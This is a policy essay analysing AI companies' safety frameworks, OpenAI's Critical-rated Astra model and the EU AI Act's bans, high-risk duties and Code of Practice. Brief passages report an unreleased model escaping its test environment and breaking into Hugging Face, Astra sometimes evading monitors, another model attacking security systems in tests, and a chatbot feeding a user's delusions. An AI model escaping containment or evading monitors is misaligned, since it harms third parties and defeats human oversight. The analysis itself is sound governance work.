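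OpenAI's change was smaller than it first appears. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", whereas the April 2025 version allows the release of models rated High if they have safeguards. But the original framework scored models after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough filters could already have qualified as medium. OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its work.

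The more significant addition was a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other company. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

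In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development or find another way to keep the model from advancing without them. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, arguing that one company's security achieves much less if models elsewhere are easy to steal.

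A British factory owner could not use a rival's lack of machine guards as a reason to remove their own. AI companies have a better excuse for matching a rival's weaker safeguards, because an unguarded machine injures the rival's own workers, while a rival's model could help start a pandemic anywhere. One company's restraint therefore does less to keep everyone safe. This is a reason to want a rule that binds all the companies, as red-line campaigners ask, and it makes any promise that a company can revise by itself look fragile.

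### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires a halt on development, which the Global Call's organisers quote as their example of a working red line.

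OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the others continue. Read literally, the framework's instruction to halt allows this, since the halt lasts only until the company has specified a standard, and OpenAI was already writing one. However, other parts of the framework require the safeguards to be working during development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

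The company gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

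OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially got its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

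OpenAI's tests show what "sufficient" meant in practice. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers, account checks and monitoring to catch those it does not refuse. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI released the model anyway, so it was judging the remaining risk rather than enforcing a prohibition.

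Still, the framework clearly changed what OpenAI did. Although no law required it to stop, the company delayed a flagship product, spent heavily on monitoring and told the public why. This is evidence against the view that only absolute bans have force, though a critic could point out that OpenAI set the standard, judged its own compliance and finished within a month.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would probably update its framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began the rewrite only after Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI was still assessing models against High and Critical thresholds in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

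The breach in Constantin's title is at least as important as Astra. During a cybersecurity test, a different unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was on the permitted side of that threshold.

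OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, with bait that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable of the two models, took the bait in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A capability threshold measures what a model could do if it tried, so a company whose framework is built on such thresholds can pay too little attention to a weaker model that is more inclined to try. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tool-using training and tests on every model at Sol's level or above, which partly addresses this problem.

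### Whether a line that may be crossed is a red line

The companies' thresholds are not red lines in the strict sense, because each company may go past them once it has safeguards.

The organisers could answer that the thresholds serve a prohibition on something else. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, lawfully keep samples of the smallpox virus under strict containment, which doesn't breach the ban on using smallpox as a weapon. In the same way, a company might lawfully hold a model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen, provided that the model never helps an attacker make one. The threshold marks when the company needs containment, and the red line prohibits the help itself. Russell's proposal is similar, since he would let a developer release a model after proving that it won't do the forbidden things.

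Whether OpenAI crossed a red line with Astra depends on how drafters word the line. The organisers' own cyber example prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous systems, and OpenAI could argue that Astra's release was controlled. The IDAIS scientists in Beijing instead wanted no AI system to be *able* to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Filters don't remove an ability, so by the Beijing wording OpenAI very probably built a model that crossed the line and then released it.

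Even on the more generous reading, the companies have not adopted the prohibition that the thresholds are supposed to serve. If OpenAI treated helping an attacker as a red line, forbidden in all circumstances, a competitor's carelessness would give it no reason to lower its safeguards. The clause allows OpenAI to lower them in that case, within limits, though OpenAI has not announced that it has used it.

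The campaign's claim is partly right. Companies already use the testing, reporting and safeguards that a red line on AI behaviour would need, and OpenAI has shown that these can delay a product, but their frameworks do not include the prohibition itself.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made the most direct attempt to grade the frameworks as risk management. In December 2025 it assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in use among the twelve would have scored 52%. SaferAI found that companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capability at which they would pause development.

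A low percentage partly reflects the choice of standard. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from, and a company may meet a criterion without writing it into its framework. The 52% figure is harder to dismiss because it depends only on what rival companies have already done.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its December 2025 index, eight experts graded eight developers in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities. The grades are expert opinions rather than measurements, and they came before Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause and before Astra.

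Both assessments mostly grade what companies have written, which differs from what they do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's High-level security rules looked respectable on paper while an unmonitored model was breaking into Hugging Face.

Regulators could check whether companies' practices match their written frameworks. California and the EU now attach some legal consequences to these frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices meet both sets of requirements.

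### Auditors and agreed limits

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

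Companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled which standards the auditors should apply. An auditor could check whether OpenAI ran the tests it described for Astra, and might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. But no auditor can tell a company that a 91.5% refusal rate is too low unless the standards include a minimum rate or some other way of deciding. Good standards in January could provide that, and the accord would then let an outsider define what is good enough, which no framework has done so far.

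OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November by proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and developers could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

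Each limit would be another early-warning threshold, but one that developers share. Sharing it addresses the reason all three companies have given for weakening their promises, which is that a developer acting alone only lets another take the lead. The arrangement would fail if a major developer stayed out, and someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. If the companies decided that together, each would be judging rivals whose permission it would soon need. The remark about never building superintelligence is closer to a red line because it puts human control above any benefit, but it commits OpenAI to nothing until someone defines losing control.

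Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, and developers already calculate it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at tasks such as breaking into a computer while hardly improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards that kind of training, and a dangerous model could stay within the limit.

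Kaplan's figures also cast doubt on training compute, the measure that governments have preferred. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. South Korea's duties for the most powerful models start at that number.

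## Where the EU AI Act's bans end and its high-risk duties begin

AI companies choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks and judge for themselves whether they have met them. EU lawmakers decided which AI practices to forbid and set duties for some of the systems they allowed. Those duties address the criticism of red lines only if they cover the practices just short of the bans and bind someone in practice.

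### Four tiers

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sort AI into four tiers by risk. Article 5 of the Act bans practices whose risk lawmakers consider unacceptable. Companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet a long set of requirements. Chatbots, deepfake generators and a few other systems are subject to transparency rules, so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves everything else unregulated, although companies may adopt voluntary codes.

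The European Commission counts nine prohibited practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by scraping faces from the internet or CCTV
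- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools
- using people's bodies or faces to deduce their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

A system can be high-risk because of its use, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and policing.

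The software's maker would have to follow Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). Article 9 requires the continuous risk management described earlier, but doesn't define "acceptable" remaining risk. The company must also check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build the software to log what it does. It must tell employers how accurate the software is and where it fails, and design it so that a person can override it. The software must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

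Article 26 requires the employer to follow the maker's instructions, put a competent person in charge of overseeing the software, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Article 27 adds an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before first use, but only for public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would therefore have to make that assessment before using CV software to hire a librarian, while a supermarket hiring a cashier would not.

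All of the Act's high-risk duties would be just as useful if nobody could carry out a prohibited practice, so they apply entirely below the red line. They are more detailed than the duties in any other text examined here.

### Neighbouring practices on either side of the line

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, picks out two points in the guidelines that connect the banned and high-risk tiers. Most systems that escape a ban through one of its exceptions count as high-risk. A high-risk system can also become part of a prohibited practice, depending on how someone uses it, because Article 5 forbids practices rather than technologies.

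| Practice | Banned | Allowed as high-risk | In neither tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Reading employees' or pupils' feelings | Reading customers' feelings; medical or safety uses at work | Judging a customer's mood from typed messages |
| Crime prediction | Rating a person from profiling or personality alone | Rating a person with the help of other evidence | Predicting which streets will have burglaries |
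| Scoring people | Penalising someone in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion | Judging whether someone can repay a loan | Detecting financial fraud |
| Police facial recognition | Live, in public, outside three exceptions | Live within the exceptions; searching recordings | Checking a traveller's face against their own passport |

The EU AI Act bars a call centre from using software to detect anger in its employees' voices. The call centre may use the same software on customers if it tells them and, eventually, meets the high-risk duties. The European Commission applies the ban to employers even if their contract with the software's seller excludes such use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban. Lawmakers added it later, which shows that they were willing to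 move a practice to a stricter tier.

Applying the exceptions for medical and safety reasons takes judgment. Detecting whether a lorry driver is falling asleep does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. It is much harder to justify software that monitors office workers for signs of unhappiness as a health measure.

Suppose police software rates a man as a likely burglar because he is 22, unemployed and scores highly for impulsiveness. Acting on that rating is illegal. If detectives already have footage of his van outside three burgled houses, they may use software to help assess his involvement, but that software counts as high-risk.

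The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the ban covers only ratings based solely on profiling or personality. This gives a police force a reason to add another piece of evidence, however weak. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of software that picks out suspicious behaviour in a crowd, which police may use if people meaningfully review the results against objective facts linked to a crime. Enforcing that condition would require checking whether officers reviewed the results or simply approved them.

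Predictions about where crime will happen probably fall outside both the bans and the high-risk duties. Statewatch's *New Technology, Old Injustice* treats them as one of the two main kinds of predictive policing, alongside predictions about people. If two districts each have 100 burglaries a year but police patrol one twice as heavily, they might record 60 burglaries there and 30 in the other. Software trained on those records will recommend sending even more patrols to the first district, where officers will then record more crime. The software has not profiled anyone, so the ban does not apply unless police use the location data to profile a person. The policing uses in Annex III concern individual people and evidence, so the high-risk duties probably don't apply either.

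The EU AI Act bans social scoring but treats ordinary credit scoring as high-risk. The ban covers a council that refuses a family a childcare place because the parents returned library books late, since that data comes from an unrelated part of their lives. A bank that looks at income and past repayments is doing ordinary credit scoring. A bank that also considers which shops a customer uses or whether their friends are in debt falls between the two. The bank and its regulator might disagree about whether that data is related to credit, and the answer decides whether the product must meet the high-risk duties or is banned.

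The bans are less precise than a list of forbidden acts might suggest. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that applying the bans in Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment.

Article 5 forbids police from using live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, except in three situations. If police search the recordings the next day, they are using a high-risk system instead. In many cases they will need approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours, and they may not run searches that have no link to a crime. The Act treats recognition after a short delay as live, so that nobody can evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not say after how many hours recognition stops counting as live.

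The ban on live biometric identification covers only law enforcement, so it does not stop a shop from scanning its customers, though data protection law might. The European Commission points out that the ban also covers only use, so companies may still sell the systems.

### Whether the police exceptions make surveillance legitimate

The three exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification let police use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

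European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, and Amnesty International campaigned for a complete ban on live facial recognition. They objected that the EU had legitimized police use of the technology by writing down, for the first time, when it is allowed. They also worried, as critics of the draft had, that police would reuse the cameras for other purposes.

Defenders of the Act reply that the exceptions do not themselves authorise live recognition. Police can use it only if their country passes a law allowing it. The Commission's guidelines devote a section to this requirement and to the need for prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Countries may adopt stricter rules or allow none of the exceptions. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify the authorities of each use.

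The reply is legally right, because a country that does nothing keeps a complete ban, but it does not meet the political part of the objection. A government that wants live recognition can now tell its parliament that the EU has approved a list of acceptable uses, and an existing list is harder to argue against than an idea. A country can also legislate beyond the list. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Attending one is a minor offence, far less serious than the exception for suspects requires. Identifying marchers live would very probably break the ban, but if the police worked from recordings, the government could argue that the use fell in the high-risk tier.

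*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic paper, separates Article 5's absolute prohibitions from its relative ones and treats the article's reach as limited. A relative prohibition is closer to a strict licence than to a red line. It may still be a good rule, and requiring a judge's approval may protect people better than an absolute ban that police ignore.

### What falls through the gaps

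The high-risk tier has its own exemption, Article 6(3), which Parliament accepted while it was arguing about facial recognition. It covers systems that, for example, perform only a narrow procedural task, tidy up work that a person has already finished, or prepare material for a human decision. A program that converts CVs into a common layout could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because any system that profiles people stays high-risk regardless of its maker's own assessment.

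A maker that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning, and a regulator may ask to see it. *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the Commission published guidance in May 2026, with examples across all eight areas. The guidance should help honest companies and give regulators a basis for challenging dishonest ones.

A company that uses the exemption must still register its product in an EU database, but the 2026 amendments removed two items from the form, including the short summary of why the company thinks its product isn't high-risk. The EU describes the new registration process as simpler and more proportionate. The public can still see that a company claimed an exemption, and on which ground, but can no longer read its reasons.

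Below the AI Act's high-risk tier the duties are very light, even for a product that could cause serious harm. A regulator could argue that the companion chatbot that fed a man's delusions broke Article 5, if it manipulated him or exploited a mental illness, and if the harm was significant and reasonably likely. That case would be hard to win against a company that had trained its chatbot only to please. If it failed, the Act's rules for chatbots would require little more than telling the man that he was talking to a machine. Annex III does not list companionship, so the company would have no duty under the Act to look for delusional users or to reduce the risk to them.

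One duty did apply to nearly every AI system, however harmless. Since February 2025, companies that made or used AI had had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. In 2026 lawmakers softened this into a duty to take measures that "support the development" of staff knowledge, because they said the original duty burdened smaller companies. Companies no longer had to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

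### A ban that depends on safeguards

The newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudifiers", which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic naked or sexual image, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The ban works like a red line for an app built to undress people in images, because no filter could make the app lawful without defeating its purpose. Such an app may still produce these images with the explicit consent of the person shown. Makers of general image generators break the law only if the forbidden images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the makers have not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The European Union lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Makers must also act when they learn that people have bypassed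 the safeguards.

Suppose testers ask an image generator 1,000 times to undress someone in a photograph, and it does so 400 times. The maker is clearly in breach. It adds filters, and the generator now does so only twice in 1,000 requests. Whether that is enough depends on the filters matching the state of the art and "sufficiently reduc[ing]" the likelihood of such images, and lawmakers gave no number. A regulator would have to decide how much residual risk to accept, even though the practice is prohibited. OpenAI had to make the same decision about Astra's refusal rate, but under the Act an authority can overrule the company and fine it.

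Critics of red lines have given little thought to this way of joining a prohibition to risk management. The duty to have safeguards still serves the ban, so it does not address other harms. But it requires companies to keep working on a product that remains on sale, and it covers exactly the banned harm.

The ban carries the same maximum fine as the older ones, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A nudifier app with annual revenue of €2 million would therefore face at most:

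€2,000,000 × 7% = €140,000

That is a weak deterrent for a business that may be able to reopen under another name, so an order to withdraw the app would probably matter more.

### How the duties slipped to 2027

The law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI both created the nudifier ban and postponed the high-risk duties. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. National governments gave final approval in the Council on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

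The high-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as CV sorting, now start in December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for delaying the high-risk duties. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The European Union said that together these had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Parliament's announcement said the delay would prevent legal uncertainty. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to when the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

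Members voted on one text containing both the postponement of the high-risk duties and the new ban, so anyone who wanted only the ban had to accept the delay or abstain. The vote therefore doesn't show that members preferred bans to duties. The text did treat the two differently, though, and the official reasons help explain why. A ban on nudifiers needs no technical standard for measuring bias. Critics have long argued that bans are cheap and duties expensive, and lawmakers gave the cost of the duties as a reason for delaying them.

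For some products, the delay will last past the new start dates. The high-risk duties will not apply to a system that is on the market before they start, unless its design changes significantly. According to the European Union, selling one unit before then is enough to qualify. A company that sells its CV software to a single employer in November 2027 can go on selling the same model to others without meeting any of the duties. Most software changes often, so many of these exemptions should lapse. But a company that knew its software was biased would have a reason not to redesign it, because a thorough fix might trigger the full set of duties.

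Systems meant for public authorities get no permanent exemption, but existing ones have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A police force that already searches recorded footage for faces could therefore go several more years without the Act's special limits on that practice, though EU data protection rules for the police already require such processing to be strictly necessary. The bans have no comparable exemption for old systems and applied to products already on sale.

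The Omnibus's one immediate change for the job applicant is that companies may now process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, under strict conditions to test their software for bias. This permission helps providers of high-risk systems prepare for a coming duty, but it explicitly creates no obligation for anyone else to look for bias.

### Who has enforced the bans

Nobody appears to have paid a fine or received an order under Article 5. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, except the nudifier ban, which is only days old, and authorities have been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2025. About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any regulatory action over prohibited practices, and no case seems to have become public since.

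It is harder to say how many of the 27 member states have authorities that can act. Governments had to name theirs by August 2025, but eleven months later the lawmakers who passed the Omnibus still cited the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason to postpone the duties. Once named, an authority also needs legal powers, staff and money.

In Ireland, for example, the government published a bill in February 2026 that would set up a national AI office by August and divide enforcement of the bans among existing bodies. The central bank would handle prohibited practices in the financial services it regulates, and the Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work. The media regulator would enforce some of the bans on online platforms, and the data protection authority would enforce some others. Each body knows its own field, but a person with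 a complaint may not know which to approach, and an unusual case could not clearly belong to any of them.

The Omnibus should help with the largest companies by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms. The office would therefore be responsible for a chatbot that generates nude images on a major social network. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a national authority asks the office to look into a company, the office must say within four months whether it will.

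The bans may have had an effect even though no one has been fined. A company that dropped a plan to monitor its employees' moods would have no reason to announce it, and cases like Hungary's new police powers take years to reach the EU's courts. But after almost two years, there is no public sign that the bans have passed the last and most demanding of the four tests.

### Deferral and the law that already applies

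Critics of red lines can point out that the EU AI Act's bans took effect on time and have since been expanded, while its high-risk duties were delayed and some were trimmed. Those duties were due 18 months after the bans and will now start almost three years after them.

Defenders of the Act answer that its high-risk duties have been delayed, not repealed. The core duties in Articles 9 to 15 are almost unchanged. Even Raposo, who considers them excessive and wanted them cut, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that Brussels has only given itself more time.

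Their better argument is that other EU law fills much of the gap. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank about €700,000 under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls, a use the AI Act would allow as high-risk. Authorities in Italy, France, Greece and the Netherlands have used the same law to fine Clearview AI for building a database of faces scraped from the internet, a practice Article 5 now also bans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if a lender relies heavily on it. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. All of this happened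 without the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the investigation of X began before the nudifier ban existed.

The rejected job applicant has some of this protection too. EU equality law forbids employers to discriminate, whether a person or a program sorts the applications, and the GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone. But she would have to suspect discrimination first, whereas the AI Act's duties would have required the software's maker to look for bias before anyone complained.

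The critics are right about which layer the lawmakers protected, but wrong to conclude that only the prohibitions have force. Neither layer of the AI Act has yet led to a known penalty, while the GDPR, an older law with general duties and no list of banned AI practices, has led to several. This fits the view that a broad, enforceable duty does more than a list of bans, although regulators have had since 2018 to build cases under the GDPR and were already in place when it began.

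The December 2027 date could still change. Colorado also postponed its duty of care before it took effect, then repealed it nine months later. Repeal would be harder in the EU, where the Commission would have to propose it and both the Parliament and the national governments would have to agree. A second delay would be easier. The law now directs the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in good time, but if they are late again, companies could repeat the argument that lawmakers accepted in 2026.

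## The EU's duties for models with systemic risk and their first enforcement

Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring software but not its duties for developers of the most powerful AI models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the developers' duties on 2 August 2026 and first used it 22 days later. By contrast, nobody is known to have enforced the Act's bans.

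### How a model enters the class

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on it. Everyone who supplies one in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act add heavier duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk comes from these capabilities and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

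The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would get there in about 23 days:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 2,000,000 seconds

Computation from every stage of training counts toward the threshold, so a developer that uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations on the first stage and 5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning has passed it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

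Computing power is a crude measure of danger, as Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models showed. But a developer knows its computing budget before training starts, and it can't test what a model can do until the model exists. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Commission may consider the model's size, test results and reach, and it presumes wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model.

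The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Designation will matter more as training becomes more efficient, since a future model could be dangerous even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

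### What Article 55 requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the computers they run on against theft and intrusion.

The article doesn't define how much testing or protection is enough. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter sets out a process much like the risk management loop described at the start.

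A company that signs the chapter writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. For each model, it then lists the systemic risks the model might pose. Four have to be on every list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks, such as serious risks to public health or fundamental rights. It tests the model, normally with help from outside evaluators, and compares the results with "risk tiers" it defined in advance.

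Suppose a developer defines three tiers for biological weapons. In the first, a model helps a novice follow published instructions. In the second, it solves the laboratory problems that usually stop novices, and in the third, it helps experts design new pathogens. If its latest model is in the first tier, the developer has to explain which safeguards make that acceptable. The Code also requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a developer whose model reached the third would have to define a fourth.

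The developer's "acceptance criteria" determine whether the remaining risk is low enough, allowing a margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. They must also send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time they release the model, although those acting in good faith may finish it slightly later.

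A signatory must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The last of these deadlines could help the man whose companion chatbot fed his delusions, because the Code covers mental harm. If the chatbot ran on a model in this class, and the model's developer had reason to suspect that the model contributed to his hospitalization, the developer would have to tell the AI Office and describe any corrective measures. Company safety frameworks contain no similar requirement for a single injured user. However, the developer may never learn of his case if another company runs the chatbot.

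*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Grok's developer signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code went far beyond the Act. Meta must still fulfil all the duties in Article 55, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

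### A layer with no line above it

The Act bans certain uses of AI, while the duties in Article 55 concern what a model is able to do. The Act contains no ban for most of the dangers that Article 55 addresses.

| Risk that every signatory must assess | Nearest proposed red line | Nearest ban in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Beijing: substantially helping anyone to design them | None |
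| Loss of control | Beijing: unapproved self-replication, undue power-seeking, deceiving regulators | None |
| Cyberattacks | Beijing: serious attacks carried out autonomously | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Global Call's examples: superhuman persuasion of large populations | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm |

The scientists in Beijing wrote prohibitions and asked governments to enforce them through testing and registration. The EU has testing and a form of registration but no such prohibitions. This is partly because lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, when the list of bans was already drafted.

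A defender of the Act could argue that it does contain a line, in two places. Under the Code, a company may not proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, whatever the model would earn. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also confirms that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recalled model would be as illegal to sell in the EU as a social scoring system. This line resembles HSE's unacceptable region, where an employer has to reduce the risk or stop. Like a duty of care, it can also cover dangers nobody foresaw.

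However, the company writes the tiers and the acceptance criteria itself, and it can revise them. It must include a tier above its current model, so the top of the scale moves up as models improve. This is sensible for an early warning but the opposite of a fixed limit. The promise not to proceed is also in the Code rather than the Act, so Meta has not made it. The power to recall a model does not establish in advance what is forbidden. The Commission would use it after judging a particular model, and it describes talks with the company as the "first tool of choice".

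The second reading fits the documents better, because a safeguard can make any capability acceptable under them. The EU has something closer to HSE's upper limit, but without a numerical value. Like the company frameworks, the EU's rules include no ALARP-style duty to keep reducing risk once the company judges it acceptable.

The Commission could change this by rejecting a company's criteria. If the AI Office told OpenAI that Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was too low, and that no model with such abilities could go on sale with a rate below 99%, it would set the limit that lawmakers left out, at least for that company.

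In an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, suggested a much simpler rule, that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. She also thought such statements might be marketing. The Act doesn't contain that rule. OpenAI called Astra's cyber abilities Critical and began selling it two days later, and the Commission has not publicly ordered any restriction.

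### The AI Office's powers and staff

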